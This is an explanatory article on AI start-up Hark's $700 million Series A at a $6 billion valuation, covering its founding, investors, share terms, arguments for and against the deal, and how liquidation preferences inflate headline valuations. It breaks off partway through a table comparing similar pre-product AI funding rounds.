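# Hark's $700 million Series A at a $6 billion valuation

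## The company, the funding round and its terms

On 21 May 2026 Hark, an artificial intelligence company in San Jose, California, announced that it had raised more than $700 million at a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Parkway Venture Capital led the round. Eleven other investors joined, including Nvidia and the venture arms of three other chipmakers, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Hark was less than a year old, employed about 70 people and had not yet released a product. Brett Adcock, its founder and chief executive, also runs Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots.

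Hark is trying to build personal AI, meaning an assistant that remembers its user, has access to the user's accounts and can act unprompted. When Hark introduced itself publicly in March 2026, it described a system that takes in speech, text and images, keeps a lasting memory of its user's preferences and goals, and anticipates their needs. Such an assistant has to be an agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking a flight, rather than only answering questions.

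Any agent of this kind runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Many start-ups rent theirs from one of the big laboratories. Hark says it will make its own model, software and device, an approach known as vertical integration. That choice probably accounts for much of the round's size, since an app on rented models needs neither a large training cluster nor a hardware team.

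### Before the round

Accounts of when Hark began differ by a few months. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* gives late 2025, but share records suggest the summer of that year. Forge's *Hark stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a sale of $9.61 million of Hark shares on 8 July 2025, with Adcock, the fund manager ARK Invest and six others as investors. Adcock was also looking for two recruiters for a "special project" that month, according to Mike Kalil's *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab*. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc, a new AI lab building 'personal intelligence'* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show that misspells the company's name, reports that Hark spent eight months in stealth before March 2026, which would also put its start in July.

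Outsiders heard of Hark in late 2025, when the news site The Information reported on a memo from Adcock to Figure's employees and investors. According to Mike Kalil, the memo said that Adcock had put $100 million of his own money into a new lab, that its first computing cluster had started up that week, and that he would be chief executive of both the lab and Figure. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches new AI lab Harc with $100M of personal capital* (2025) is dated 18 December.

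It is unclear how Hark accounted for that $100 million. Forge puts the company's total funding at $709.72 million, which is the sum of the July 2025 share sales and the May 2026 round, with no separate entry for Adcock's money. Stock Analysis' *Hark Stock* gives $800 million, which appears to be $700 million plus Adcock's $100 million. Forge also names Adcock among the investors in the May round, though Hark did not include him in its own list. Some of his earlier money may therefore have been converted into shares in May, which would mean outsiders invested less than $700 million, but no public source confirms or rules this out.

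Hark hired quickly. Drew reported in *Internal memo*, for The Information, that it had more than 30 engineers. By the public launch on 24 March 2026, it had more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers, including hardware people from Apple, Tesla and Meta. By May the number was about 70, the figure Stock Analysis lists.

Hark's best-known recruit is its head of design, Abidur Chowdhury, who came from Apple. He presented the iPhone Air at Apple's September 2025 event and left two months later, according to *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (Wong, 2026). Hark calls him "the lead designer for the iPhone", a broader claim than reporters made. Gizmodo's *Figure AI Founder and iPhone Air Designer Team Up on Mystery AI* describes him as a major designer at Apple who apparently led design work on the Air, which sold poorly despite good reviews.

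At the launch, Hark also announced a deal for a cluster of "thousands" of B200s, Nvidia's chips for AI data centres, due to start running in April. The company wanted them for pre-training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of general data, and for post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks and behaviour. Hark did not give the exact number of chips or the price. The size of the December cluster is also unknown.

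Hark's plans grew later in 2026, when it announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia for "gigawatt-scale" capacity on Vera Rubin, the hardware generation after the B200's. A few thousand B200s, at roughly a kilowatt each, need several megawatts, while a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The announcement included no price or delivery date, so the only cluster relevant to Hark's position in May is the one with thousands of B200s.

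### The investors

Hark named twelve investors. Besides Parkway, six are investment firms: Align Ventures, ARK Invest, Brookfield, Greycroft, Prime Movers Lab and Tamarack Global. Four are venture arms, through which large corporations buy stakes in start-ups: AMD Ventures, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures, which belong to chipmakers, and Salesforce Ventures, which belongs to the business-software company Salesforce. The twelfth is Nvidia, which Hark listed as the company itself rather than a venture arm.

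That difference may not mean much. AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), named AMD itself as their client and the investor, whereas Hark named AMD Ventures. Forge lists "Nvidia Ventures" on one page and "Nvidia" on another. A corporate venture arm generally invests its parent's money, so the label is better evidence of which office made the decision than of who bears the loss.

Parkway's role is more certain, because its lawyers, DLA Piper (2026), confirmed five days after the announcement that they had advised it as lead investor. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, which the other investors then accept. Parkway's judgement of Hark's value therefore matters more than the participation of any of the famous investors, including the chipmakers that most of the coverage focused on.

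Nobody has published how much each investor, including Nvidia, put in. Hark called the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than the company accepted, but did not say by how much. The investment bank Qatalyst Partners advised Hark on the deal.

AT&T, the American telephone company, invested in Hark separately, after the $700 million round in May, as part of an agreement to connect Hark's future devices to AT&T's mobile network. ISE Magazine's *AT&T Invests in Hark to Develop AI-Native Consumer Devices* does not give the amount.

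### The price and the share terms

Hark called the round a Series A, which is normally a start-up's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Any such round has two valuations. The post-money valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The pre-money valuation is the post-money valuation minus the money raised, which is what the investors agreed the company was worth before they invested.

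For Hark the sums are short:

- Share of the company sold: $700 million ÷ $6 billion ≈ 11.7%
- Pre-money valuation: $6 billion − $700 million = $5.3 billion

Hark said it raised "more than" $700 million, so the new investors' stake is at least 11.7% and the pre-money valuation is at most $5.3 billion. If it raised $750 million, the stake would be 12.5% and the pre-money valuation $5.25 billion.

The round seems to have exceeded $700 million only slightly. Forge lists 18,490,978 new shares at $37.86 each, which comes to about $700.07 million. At that price, a $6 billion company has roughly 158.5 million shares, and the new ones make up 11.7% of them. These figures are consistent with one another and with Hark's announcement.

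Forge says it bases its valuations on certificates of incorporation. In standard American venture capital documents, such as the National Venture Capital Association's template *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the certificate sets the powers, preferences and special rights of each class of a company's stock, so it is a good source for share terms. The rest of Forge's page is less reliable. It wrongly describes Hark as a maker of network technology for "secure and efficient data exchange", a description that may belong to another company of the same name.

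Hark's announcement contained no share terms, but they were visible within days on Forge's *Hark IPO* page, which was updated on 23 May. The new shares carry a "1x non-participating" liquidation preference, which gives investors the right to be paid back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. "1x" means that holders can claim back one times what they paid, and "non-participating" means that they must choose between taking that money and converting their shares into ordinary ones to split the proceeds with everybody else.

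If Hark were sold for $2 billion, the May investors would as ordinary shareholders get 11.7% of that, about $233 million, so they would take their $700 million back instead. Converting to ordinary shares would pay better only above a sale price of about $6 billion. Between $700 million and that price, they would get their money back and no more, while Adcock, the staff and the other shareholders would absorb the fall in value. These terms are ordinary for venture capital, and mild, since some investors negotiate for two or three times their money, or for their money back plus a share of the remainder. Forge lists no dividend on the new shares and ranks the earlier preferred shares equally with them for repayment.

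Forge estimates that Hark was worth $80.42 million after the July 2025 share sale. (It labels those shares "Series A-1", although the sale was closer in size to what most people would call a seed round.) The $6 billion valuation ten months later is about 75 times that estimate. The price per share rose more, from $0.34 to $37.86, or about 111 times. The two multiples differ because Forge's figures imply about 236 million shares in July 2025 and only 158.5 million in May 2026. Hark may have merged or cancelled shares in between, or Forge's July estimate may be off. Either way the multiple is rough, and in July 2025 Hark did not yet have Adcock's $100 million or a cluster of B200s.

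### What Hark promised and what it left out

Hark said the money would speed up its work on personalised AI and hardware. The short version of Bloomberg's report carried by Stock Analysis also lists the Nvidia training cluster as a use of the money. Hark did not say how it would divide the funds.

Hark committed to releasing its AI models first, "later this summer", with early access for users, followed by devices designed for those models. In March it had promised the devices "soon after" the software. By May it had dropped the word "soon", and neither statement gave a date for the hardware.

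The Next Web noted that Hark had not disclosed the device's form, its target price, the country where it would first go on sale or any customer pipeline. Hark had no revenue to report. TechCrunch called the product a "secretive 'universal' AI interface" in its headline on the day of the announcement.

The nearest thing to a clue about the device's shape was a trademark application. GleanMark's *HARK Trademark* shows that the company, under its legal name Hark Labs, Inc., applied on 11 March 2026 to protect the name for a range of goods that includes hardware for "intelligent voice-controlled devices and electronic personal assistants". Applicants usually list more goods than they plan to sell, so the application is consistent with the listening and talking device Hark had already said it wanted, but doesn't establish what shape it would take.

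Hark has since released two software products but no device. It released Handoff, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, in the summer of 2026 and Hark Pro, an assistant, on 6 October. Wong reported that day that Hark was still not ready to share anything about its hardware, which Stock Analysis now lists for 2027.

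## What supporters and sceptics of the investment argue

Hark's investors agreed to a $6 billion valuation before the public could try anything the company had made, so the case for the round rests mostly on predictions about how people will use AI. Adcock and Chowdhury have set out those predictions in interviews, a memo and press releases, while the investors have said much less. The only published doubts about this round come from press commentary. Executives and founders have raised similar doubts about AI start-ups or hardware in general.

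### The case for Hark

Adcock and Chowdhury's argument has roughly five premises:

1. Today's AI assistants do not know their user. Hark complained in May that they have "no persistent memory of who you are", and Adcock promised one that "actually knows you".
2. People reach AI through chat windows and through devices that predate it. Adcock called those devices "fundamentally pre-AI" in a January 2026 memo, which AIChief's *Apple to AI* quotes in its retelling of a TechCrunch interview with Chowdhury.
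3. Models, software and devices work best when one company develops them together. Adcock said at the Hark launch in March that personal AI "only becomes possible when the entire stack is built together".
4. Almost nobody else is attempting this for ordinary people. Adcock described his product as one that "everyone deserves but no one has built yet", and Chowdhury told TechCrunch that very few people were "really going after what the future is".
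5. A new company has no old products to protect. Chowdhury only hinted at this, when he complained that "everything's been designed around these existing platforms".

If all five are true, Hark has an early position in what Adcock calls "the next computing platform", and $6 billion is far less than the value of Apple or Google, which control the current platform.

The complaint about memory was out of date when Hark made it, since OpenAI had added memory to ChatGPT in 2024. A fairer complaint is that existing assistants remember some facts about their users but mostly wait for instructions. Adcock wants a system that "begins to think like you and sometimes ahead of you". Chowdhury gives more practical examples, such as filling in forms, moving information between devices, booking travel and organising a home renovation. He said such chores take up "entire evenings" and weigh on him during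 the working day. A chatbot can advise on all of them, but the user may still have to do most of the work.

Chowdhury criticises chat windows by comparing them to the command line, the text-only screen on which people once typed instructions to computers. The original Macintosh replaced typed commands with on-screen pictures and a mouse to point at them, which let far more people use computers. He told Wong that Hark's goal is almost "to build the mouse" for AI. The comparison is only partly right, because command-line users had to learn a special vocabulary, while a chatbot accepts plain English. But users of both have to know what to ask for, which seems to be the problem Chowdhury wants to fix.

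He also argues for a new device. On a phone, an assistant is usually one app among many, and Apple or Google decides what it may read, when it may listen and whether it can run in the background. Chowdhury would prefer intelligence "at the base layer of everything we touched". On its own device, Hark could give its assistant whatever access the user allowed. Even with its own device, Hark would still depend on airlines, banks and shops to let the assistant use their websites.

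Adcock told Bloomberg that Hark was working on several devices, some to carry and some for the home (Curry, 2026, *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices with New Venture*). He has also said on a podcast that he wants to replace phones and computers, and that an AI operating system may take the place of the app store. These remarks come from a machine-written summary, Summify's *4 wild AI predictions from a $39B tech founder*, so the wording may not be his.

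### Why build everything together

Vertical integration matters most for an assistant like the one Hark describes, which listens, sees and answers in real time. The microphones and cameras determine what the model receives. The model's size affects how fast it replies and, if it runs on the device, how much battery it uses. A company that controls both the device and the model can train the model on the sounds and images the device will pick up, or change the device if the model handles them poorly. A company that rents its model and runs on someone else's phone has little control over either.

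The best outside support for this view comes from Matt Rogers, who worked on the first iPhone and co-founded Nest, a maker of smart-home devices. In *I worked on the first iPhone under Steve Jobs before selling Nest* (2025), he advised founders to "own the full stack", as Apple does with its phones and Tesla does with its cars and chargers. He recalled that an early iPhone prototype had the click wheel of an iPod. Apple's engineers found that it made scrolling through contacts feel like using a rotary phone, so they scrapped it, which a software company working on somebody else's phone could not have done.

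Rogers was not writing about Hark, though, and parts of his article count against the company. He warned against putting the world's best minds to work on "models destined for commoditization", meaning models so alike that customers choose between them mainly on price. If he is right, Hark could rent a model, control everything else, and save much of the money it is spending on pre-training. Rogers also wrote that hardware founders "truly have one shot" at a device's core design before they ship it, whereas software makers can keep fixing their product after release.

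Doing everything at once also gives Hark more ways to fail, because its full plan requires a competitive model, a good assistant and a device people want. As an illustration, if each had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight, while a company that needed only a good assistant would succeed one time in two. The real chances are not independent, because the same leadership and money are behind all three, and Hark could survive a failed device by selling its assistant on phones. Even so, vertical integration has to make the product much better to justify the added risk.

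Adcock has a rough answer to this. In Summify's account of the podcast, he argued that hard problems are usually two to five times as difficult as easy ones but can bring results a hundred or even a million times better, partly because fewer people compete to solve them. If "five times as difficult" means one-fifth the chance of success, a hundredfold payoff still makes the hard project worth 20 times as much on average. So the argument works if his numbers are even roughly right. But he offered them as a rule of thumb, and people who succeed at hard things probably underestimate how often others fail.

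### Why so much money, and why Adcock

In an article headlined "Hark's $6 Billion Valuation With No Product Actually Makes Sense", Renana Ashkenazi, a Forbes contributor who is not among Hark's named investors, offered a reason for a company to raise $700 million before releasing anything. The subheading gives the thesis: "When building is cheap, capital becomes the moat." In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. PulseAugur's *Hark raises $700M at $6B valuation pre-product, backed by AI chip giants* reproduces both lines and adds a machine-written summary. According to the summary, AI tools have made ordinary software easy to copy, but computing power and the people who can use it well remain scarce, and a start-up has to pay for both in advance.

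Adcock agrees that talent is scarce. According to Summify, he estimates that only 20 to 30 people in California can build the most advanced models, and says that Meta offers such people tens of millions of dollars over four years. At that price, a few hires could use up an ordinary Series A. Adcock also said he prefers recruits who care about the mission to "mercenaries", which would make a large funding round somewhat less useful to him.

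The Next Web similarly argued that chip supply often holds back AI hardware companies in 2026, and that a start-up with Nvidia and AMD among its shareholders can probably worry about it less than most. The same article said in Adcock's favour that he "has shipped hardware before, at Archer and Figure". It also credited Hark with integrating models and "silicon" from the beginning, which goes further than Hark's own announcements, which promised devices but no chips of its own design.

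Parkway, ARK and Intel Capital do not seem to have published their reasons for investing. Intel Capital posted Hark's press release on its website. The closest thing to a statement from Parkway's side came from its lawyer at DLA Piper, Adam Brenner, who praised the firm's relationship with its clients and called the deal a "landmark financing". Gilion's *Parkway Venture Capital*, an investor-directory profile, describes a firm that likes to back "visionary leaders" and lists Figure AI among its holdings. Parkway had therefore probably worked with Adcock before, so it would know him better than most investors do, and it also has a stake in his reputation.

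Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, came closest to giving a reason to invest. In Hark's March launch announcement, he predicted an era of agents that "act on our behalf" and said building them takes "enormous compute". He was speaking about a customer for Nvidia's chips, two months before the round, and did not mention what Hark might be worth.

### Doubts about the price

The simplest objection is that the price outran the evidence. It goes roughly like this:

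1. In May 2026 Hark had no released product, no revenue and no public description of its device.
2. Investors therefore had to rely on Adcock's reputation, his employees' careers and whatever Hark showed them in private.
3. A famous founder and a good demonstration are weak evidence that customers will want a product.
4. So $6 billion was too much to pay, even if the idea turns out to be good.

No critic has published this whole argument about Hark. The Next Web came closest, writing that what the round "does not buy is product-market fit", meaning evidence that enough customers want a product to sustain a business. It also called Hark's description of its product "less crisp than what it has raised". In March, Gizmodo had dryly described Archer, Adcock's electric aircraft company, as one that "investors believe will eventually make revenue", and had written that Figure, another of his earlier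 ventures, "makes impressive demos". Neither Gizmodo remark concerns Hark's price, but a reader who agrees with them will be wary of paying for another demonstration.

Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, gave a harsher judgement five months before the round. Fortune (2025) reported that he called companies worth billions of dollars with no revenue "clearly a bubble" and "insane". He did not name Hark, which was barely known at the time, but it later fitted his description. As a general test, this is too strict. It would rule out many drug developers, which spend years on research before they can sell anything. Venture investors who wait for revenue also generally pay more for their shares.

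Hark has a head of design and hardware engineers from Apple, but the value of that experience is also open to doubt. *Oh the Humanity: Why You Can't Build Apple with Venture Capital* discusses Humane, which raised $230 million, about a third of Hark's round, and spent six years on a wearable AI device that failed. The essay quotes a former Apple designer who later succeeded with a start-up and wished he could teach Apple alumni "to help them un-learn The Apple Way". Experience at Apple presumably helps with making a device well, but it is less clear that it helps a small company find out whether anyone wants the device.

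Supporters can reply that the investors had evidence the public lacked, which is quite likely for a round of this size. They may have tried working software, questioned the engineers and seen designs for the hardware. But Hark has not disclosed what it showed them, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence was.

Ashkenazi's argument does not settle the matter either, because it is about chips and engineers, which are scarce but which money can secure. The Next Web worries that customers may be scarcer, and Hark could spend the whole $700 million well and still not find them.

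### Doubts about beating the large companies

Other sceptics accept that personal AI is a good idea and doubt that Hark will be the company to profit from it. Their case has these steps:

1. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about its user. Wong put it this way: "The less AI knows about you, the less potentially helpful it can be."
2. Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have enormous numbers of users. Between them they hold much of those users' data and make many of their devices.
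3. They are adding the same features to their assistants and planning devices of their own.
4. Hark must therefore persuade people to hand their data to a company they have never heard of, and perhaps to buy another device, in return for something they may soon get from a company they already use.

This view also comes from press commentary. Wong had not tried Hark's device, and had not yet used its software with his own account, when he wrote in October that "thousands of startups" were selling the same sort of agent. He had already seen Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri and Samsung's Galaxy AI suggest what to do next, and called Hark's version "nothing revolutionary". He was still curious about the hardware, and thought an agent could save time on complicated requests.

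Curry argued in March that phones suit AI better than new devices do. He noted that most people type to chatbots, and that a phone is better for typing than a pin or a pair of glasses. Phones also have good cameras and fast processors, and people are already comfortable talking to them. Meta sold seven million smart glasses in 2025, while all makers together sold 1.2 billion smartphones. Curry worried that money spent on new AI devices could become a sunk cost, especially if people object to cameras and microphones that are always on.

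Chowdhury agrees with some of this. He told TechCrunch that he was not "the biggest believer" in wearable AI and felt uncomfortable about pins with cameras. Curry's comparison with glasses and pins may therefore not apply to whatever Hark is making. Curry's praise of the phone is a stronger objection, because a device that replaces the phone has to do nearly everything a phone does before its owner can leave the phone at home.

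Hark's best reply is that large companies move slowly when a new product threatens an old one. Apple earns a great deal from iPhones and its app store, so it has little reason to build a device that makes apps unnecessary. The Next Web noted that even Apple had spent a year trying to work out what its AI on devices should look like. This reply is much less convincing for OpenAI, which has no phone or app store business of comparable size to defend. OpenAI is also planning a speaker without a screen, according to *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker built to feel* (Constantin, 2026). The claim that almost nobody else is attempting this, already doubtful in March, now looks weaker.

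It is also not obvious that ordinary people want such a product. Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in August that AI would probably take longer than he had expected to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone. Supporters of Hark can take this as a sign that existing products have not served most people well. But Altman's explanation was that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize", and Hark would have to change it more than OpenAI does, starting with far fewer users.

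Sceptics do not always have both kinds of doubt. Somebody who thinks $6 billion was too much might have been willing to invest at $1 billion. Others might expect Apple or Google to win, but also expect one of them to buy Hark for its engineers.

### Where the two sides agree and disagree

The two sides agree on some points. Wong and Curry do not deny that an assistant with memory and access to accounts could be useful, nor does Chowdhury dispute that people will have to trust Hark with their data to get one. Both sides accept that hardware is slow and expensive to develop.

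They disagree about whether a phone is good enough, whether one young company can do three difficult things at once, and whether the large companies are too attached to their existing products to do them first. They also disagree about how much an outsider should infer from the investors' confidence. Most of this comes down to five questions:

1. How large would Hark have to become, and how likely would that have to be, for $6 billion to be a reasonable price?
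2. Does the money from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm show that they think highly of Hark's technology, or mainly that they want to sell chips?
3. Does Adcock's record at his earlier companies make it more likely that Hark will deliver a product people pay for?
4. Are Hark's models and its assistant better than what people can already get elsewhere?
5. Does personal AI need a new device at all?

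## What a $6 billion price means for a company without a product

By Forge's figures, the May investors paid $37.86 a share for 18.5 million of Hark's 158.5 million shares. The $6 billion valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody offered that price for the other 140 million, which belong to Adcock, the staff and earlier investors.

Multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares works well for a company on the stock market, because its shares are normally all alike. But Hark's preferred shares from the May round have a liquidation preference, so they pay as much as ordinary shares if the company does well and more if it is sold for a low price. Applying their price to every share therefore makes the company look more valuable than it is.

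### How large the overstatement is

Finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017) for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the post-money valuation was 48% above their estimate of fair value and overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56%. By their estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

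Their method has four steps:

1. Read each company's certificate of incorporation to find out what every class of share receives in a sale, a closure or an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on the stock market.
2. Model the company's future value as a random path. Gornall and Strebulaev assumed a volatility of 90% a year, nearly three times that of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and an average of four years until one of those three events.
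3. Calculate what each class would receive at every possible value, and discount those payments to today.
4. Find the value of the company today at which the newest shares are worth exactly what investors paid for them.

The fourth step assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares, $37.86 each, and the method uses that price to work out what the other shares are worth. It therefore cannot show whether Hark's investors overpaid. If they did, the true value would be even lower than the method's estimate.

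The paper's main example is the payments company Square, which sold $150 million of new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. This gave it a post-money valuation of $6 billion, the same headline figure as Hark's. The buyers had the right to be repaid before everyone else if the company was sold, and were guaranteed at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square went public a year later at $9 a share, the October investors received $93 million of extra shares under the guarantee, at the expense of the other owners.

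Hark's terms, as Forge lists them, are much milder than Square's, so the gap should be smaller. The closest case in the paper is a hypothetical company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation, with a 1x liquidation preference and no special rights. Its fair value is $771 million, so the headline figure is 30% too high. If earlier investors had put in very little, as Hark's had in July 2025, the overstatement would be 35%. At that rate, Hark's fair value would be about $4.4 billion ($6 billion divided by 1.35).

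That estimate is rough. A post-money valuation usually includes shares reserved for future employees but not yet issued, and the size of Hark's reserve is not public. Without a reserve, the overstatement in the invented case falls from 30% to 23%. Hark may also take longer than four years to reach a sale or an IPO, which would make its investors' protection worth less today. When Gornall and Strebulaev doubled the average wait, the overstatement for the median unicorn fell from 37% to 29%.

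Their later research also suggests a smaller gap. Their first model mostly left out the effect of future funding rounds, in which new investors get their own protections. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) adds those rounds and applies the new model to 37,000 rounds at 19,000 companies. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56% more than ordinary shares on average. But a later draft finds that ignoring future rounds more than doubles the apparent effect of liquidation preferences on valuation. Since a liquidation preference is the only notable protection Forge lists for Hark, $4.4 billion is probably too low. If the investors paid a fair price, about $5 billion seems more likely.

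*Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020), which followed 17,242 start-ups, treats the gap as a known upward bias in later-stage valuations.

A company with a low fair value can still succeed. In 2008, after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back in a sale. Its post-money valuation rose by 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell by 67%, leaving it at a quarter of the post-money valuation. SpaceX went public in the first half of 2026 at $1.7 trillion, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report on American venture capital.

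Strong investor protections tend to go with worse results. Among the 51 unicorns in the study that had since been sold, gone public or closed, those with the worst outcomes had an average overstatement of 113%, against 43% for those with the best. A struggling company may have to offer generous terms to keep its headline price up. Hark apparently did not, but this counts only slightly in its favour because mild terms are now nearly universal. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers 162 deals the law firm worked on, found a 1x preference in 97.5% of them and non-participating shares in 98.1%.

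### Who loses if Hark sells for $2 billion

In the hypothetical $2 billion sale described earlier, the May investors would take back their $700 million, leaving $1.3 billion for the owners of the other 140 million shares, or about $9.30 a share. If all shares were equal, every owner would get about $12.60 a share. The example relies on Forge's listing because Hark has not published its share terms.

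So if Hark's value fell by two-thirds, the May investors would lose nothing, while other shareholders would lose about three-quarters of the May share price on each share. An engineer who joined in June and valued a share grant at $37.86 a share would have overestimated it, even if the investors had judged Hark correctly.

The May investors would probably lose their liquidation preference in an IPO, because preferred shares usually convert automatically into ordinary ones when a company goes public. If Hark's certificate follows that pattern, a $2 billion IPO would leave them with shares worth $233 million, a loss of two-thirds of their money. Square's investors wanted a separate guarantee to protect them from this kind of loss.

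The preference is also worth most while Hark still has the cash. If the company had shut down the day after the round, the investors could have recovered nearly everything. Once Hark has spent the money on chips and salaries, they can recover only what a buyer will pay for whatever remains.

### What has to happen for the investors to profit

Early investors in start-ups commonly want a successful investment to return ten times what they put in, which would be $7 billion on Hark's $700 million round.

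At first sight, Hark would need to be worth $60 billion for that. But it will almost certainly issue more shares, and each new issue reduces the percentage that existing owners hold, which investors call dilution. Four more rounds that each sold 11.7% of the company would leave the May investors with about 61% of their original percentage. With 40% dilution, the stake shrinks from 11.7% to 7%:

- Hark at $10 billion: 7% is worth $700 million, the amount invested
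- Hark at $100 billion: 7% is worth $7 billion, ten times the amount invested

Issuing new shares gives Hark money it can use to grow, but it also dilutes existing shareholders. Hark can therefore become two-thirds more valuable than it was in May without its May investors making a profit.

Now suppose that Hark has some chance of reaching $100 billion and otherwise ends up worthless. The investors' average return depends on that chance. The last column converts that return to a yearly rate over an assumed seven years.

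| Chance of reaching $100 billion | Average money back per $1 invested | Yearly return over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.50 | −9% |
| 10% | $1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | $2.00 | 10% |
| 30% | $3.00 | 17% |

With a one-in-ten chance, which would be extraordinarily high for most start-ups, an investor would only break even on average. An investor who wants 15% a year would need to believe the chance is about 27%.

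Hark could also end up somewhere in between, so "otherwise worthless" is too harsh. If it had a 10% chance of reaching $100 billion, a 30% chance of a modest sale in which the preference returned the investors' money, and a 60% chance of returning nothing, the average would be $1.30 per dollar invested, or less than 4% a year. This estimate also assumes that later investors do not get the right to be paid before the May investors, which they often negotiate when a company is in trouble.

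Few companies reach a $100 billion valuation. PitchBook-NVCA's table of leading private American start-ups at the end of June 2026 lists five above that level: Anthropic at $965 billion, OpenAI at $852 billion, Stripe at $159 billion, Databricks at $134 billion and Waymo at $126 billion. The weapons maker Anduril was next at $61 billion. Like Hark's, these are post-money valuations, so they have the same upward bias.

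### Whether a few huge successes can pay for the failures

Venture investors usually answer calculations like this by saying that returns follow a "power law", meaning that very few companies produce most of the profit. A fund can lose its money on most of its investments and still do well if it owns part of one enormous success, so it should not worry much about the most likely outcome for any single company.

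The year 2026 is an extreme example of this pattern. PitchBook-NVCA expects the IPOs of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI together to create more value than all other exits by venture-backed American companies since 2000. Success can also come quickly. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding software, for $60 billion. If Hark reached that value, a 7% stake would be worth $4.2 billion, six times the $700 million invested.

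But how well the argument works depends on the entry price. Suppose a fund makes ten equal investments on Hark's terms, and one company grows to $100 billion while the other nine fail completely. The fund only gets its money back. To triple its money, it would need the successful company to reach $300 billion.

A fund that invests at a typical Series A valuation can earn the same multiple from a much smaller company. In the first half of 2026, the median American Series A had a pre-money valuation of $64 million and raised $19.4 million, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Adding the two gives a post-money valuation of about $83 million. With the same 40% dilution, a tenfold return requires the company to reach about $1.4 billion, and a hundredfold return requires $14 billion, compared with $1 trillion for Hark.

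Supporters of the investment can reply that they are betting on an outcome like $1 trillion. If Hark replaced the phone, it could be worth far more than $100 billion. In the calculation above, a 1% chance of $1 trillion adds as much to the average return as a 10% chance of $100 billion. An investor who accepted both probabilities would expect to double their money, even if Hark failed in the other 89% of cases.

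This is the best argument for the price, but it is very hard to check. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of reaching $1 trillion from a 0.1% chance by looking at a company less than a year old, yet the first would justify a large part of the valuation and the second almost none of it. The limited evidence suggests caution. An estimated 5,674 American start-ups raised venture money for the first time in the first half of 2026, while only SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are worth anywhere near $1 trillion. Hark has far more money and better-known staff than the average start-up, so its chances should be much better than average, but they could be a hundred times better and still be below 1%.

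PitchBook-NVCA similarly concludes that, across the whole market, a few companies will earn most of the returns even if AI succeeds, so funding many at high prices "leaves many of those entries exposed".

### How unusual the price was in 2026

Hark raised money in a market that already favoured AI companies. They took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that investors put into American start-ups in the first half of the year, or 86%. Over the first nine months their share was 82.7%, according to PitchBook-NVCA figures quoted by Cooley. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) gives a lower share for the first quarter, just over 60%. Carta counts only companies that use its share-record software, which together raised $30.4 billion that quarter, so its data cannot include all of the giant rounds.

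Even in this market, Hark's price stands out among Series A rounds:

| Group of companies | Valuation | Hark's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Median Series A, first half of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA) | $64 million pre-money | 83 times as much |
| Median Series A for foundation-model start-ups, first quarter (Carta) | About $300 million | Roughly 20 times as much |
| Threshold for the top 5% of Series A rounds, second quarter (Walker) | Over $500 million post-money | Up to 12 times as much |
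| Median Series D or later, first half of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA) | $2.03 billion pre-money | 2.6 times as much |

The third row comes from *Series A liftoff* (Walker, 2026), a short note on start-up data by Carta's head of research. Walker suggests that very large funds may be competing for a small set of "highly pedigreed" founders, a description that fits Adcock well.

The Series D comparison in the fourth row may be the most informative. Hark's investors took on the risk of an early investment at a higher price than most Series D companies get, even though those companies have usually been selling something for years. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) describes early investments as riskier but with more room to grow, while at Series D and beyond results vary less and the exit values needed for a good return become "exceptionally large".

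Part of the gap comes from the "Series A" label, since most companies that raise a Series A do not have to pay for a large training cluster. Comparing Hark with other expensive AI laboratories is therefore fairer than comparing it with the median start-up.

### Other AI companies that raised large sums before a product

Several companies had made similar deals before Hark. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build a superhuman AI safely before selling anything else. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, co-founded AMI Labs to develop "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave. Project Prometheus is Jeff Bezos's company for using AI in engineering and manufacturing.

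| Company | Raised before a product | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion, September 2024 | $5 billion | 20% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | 17% |
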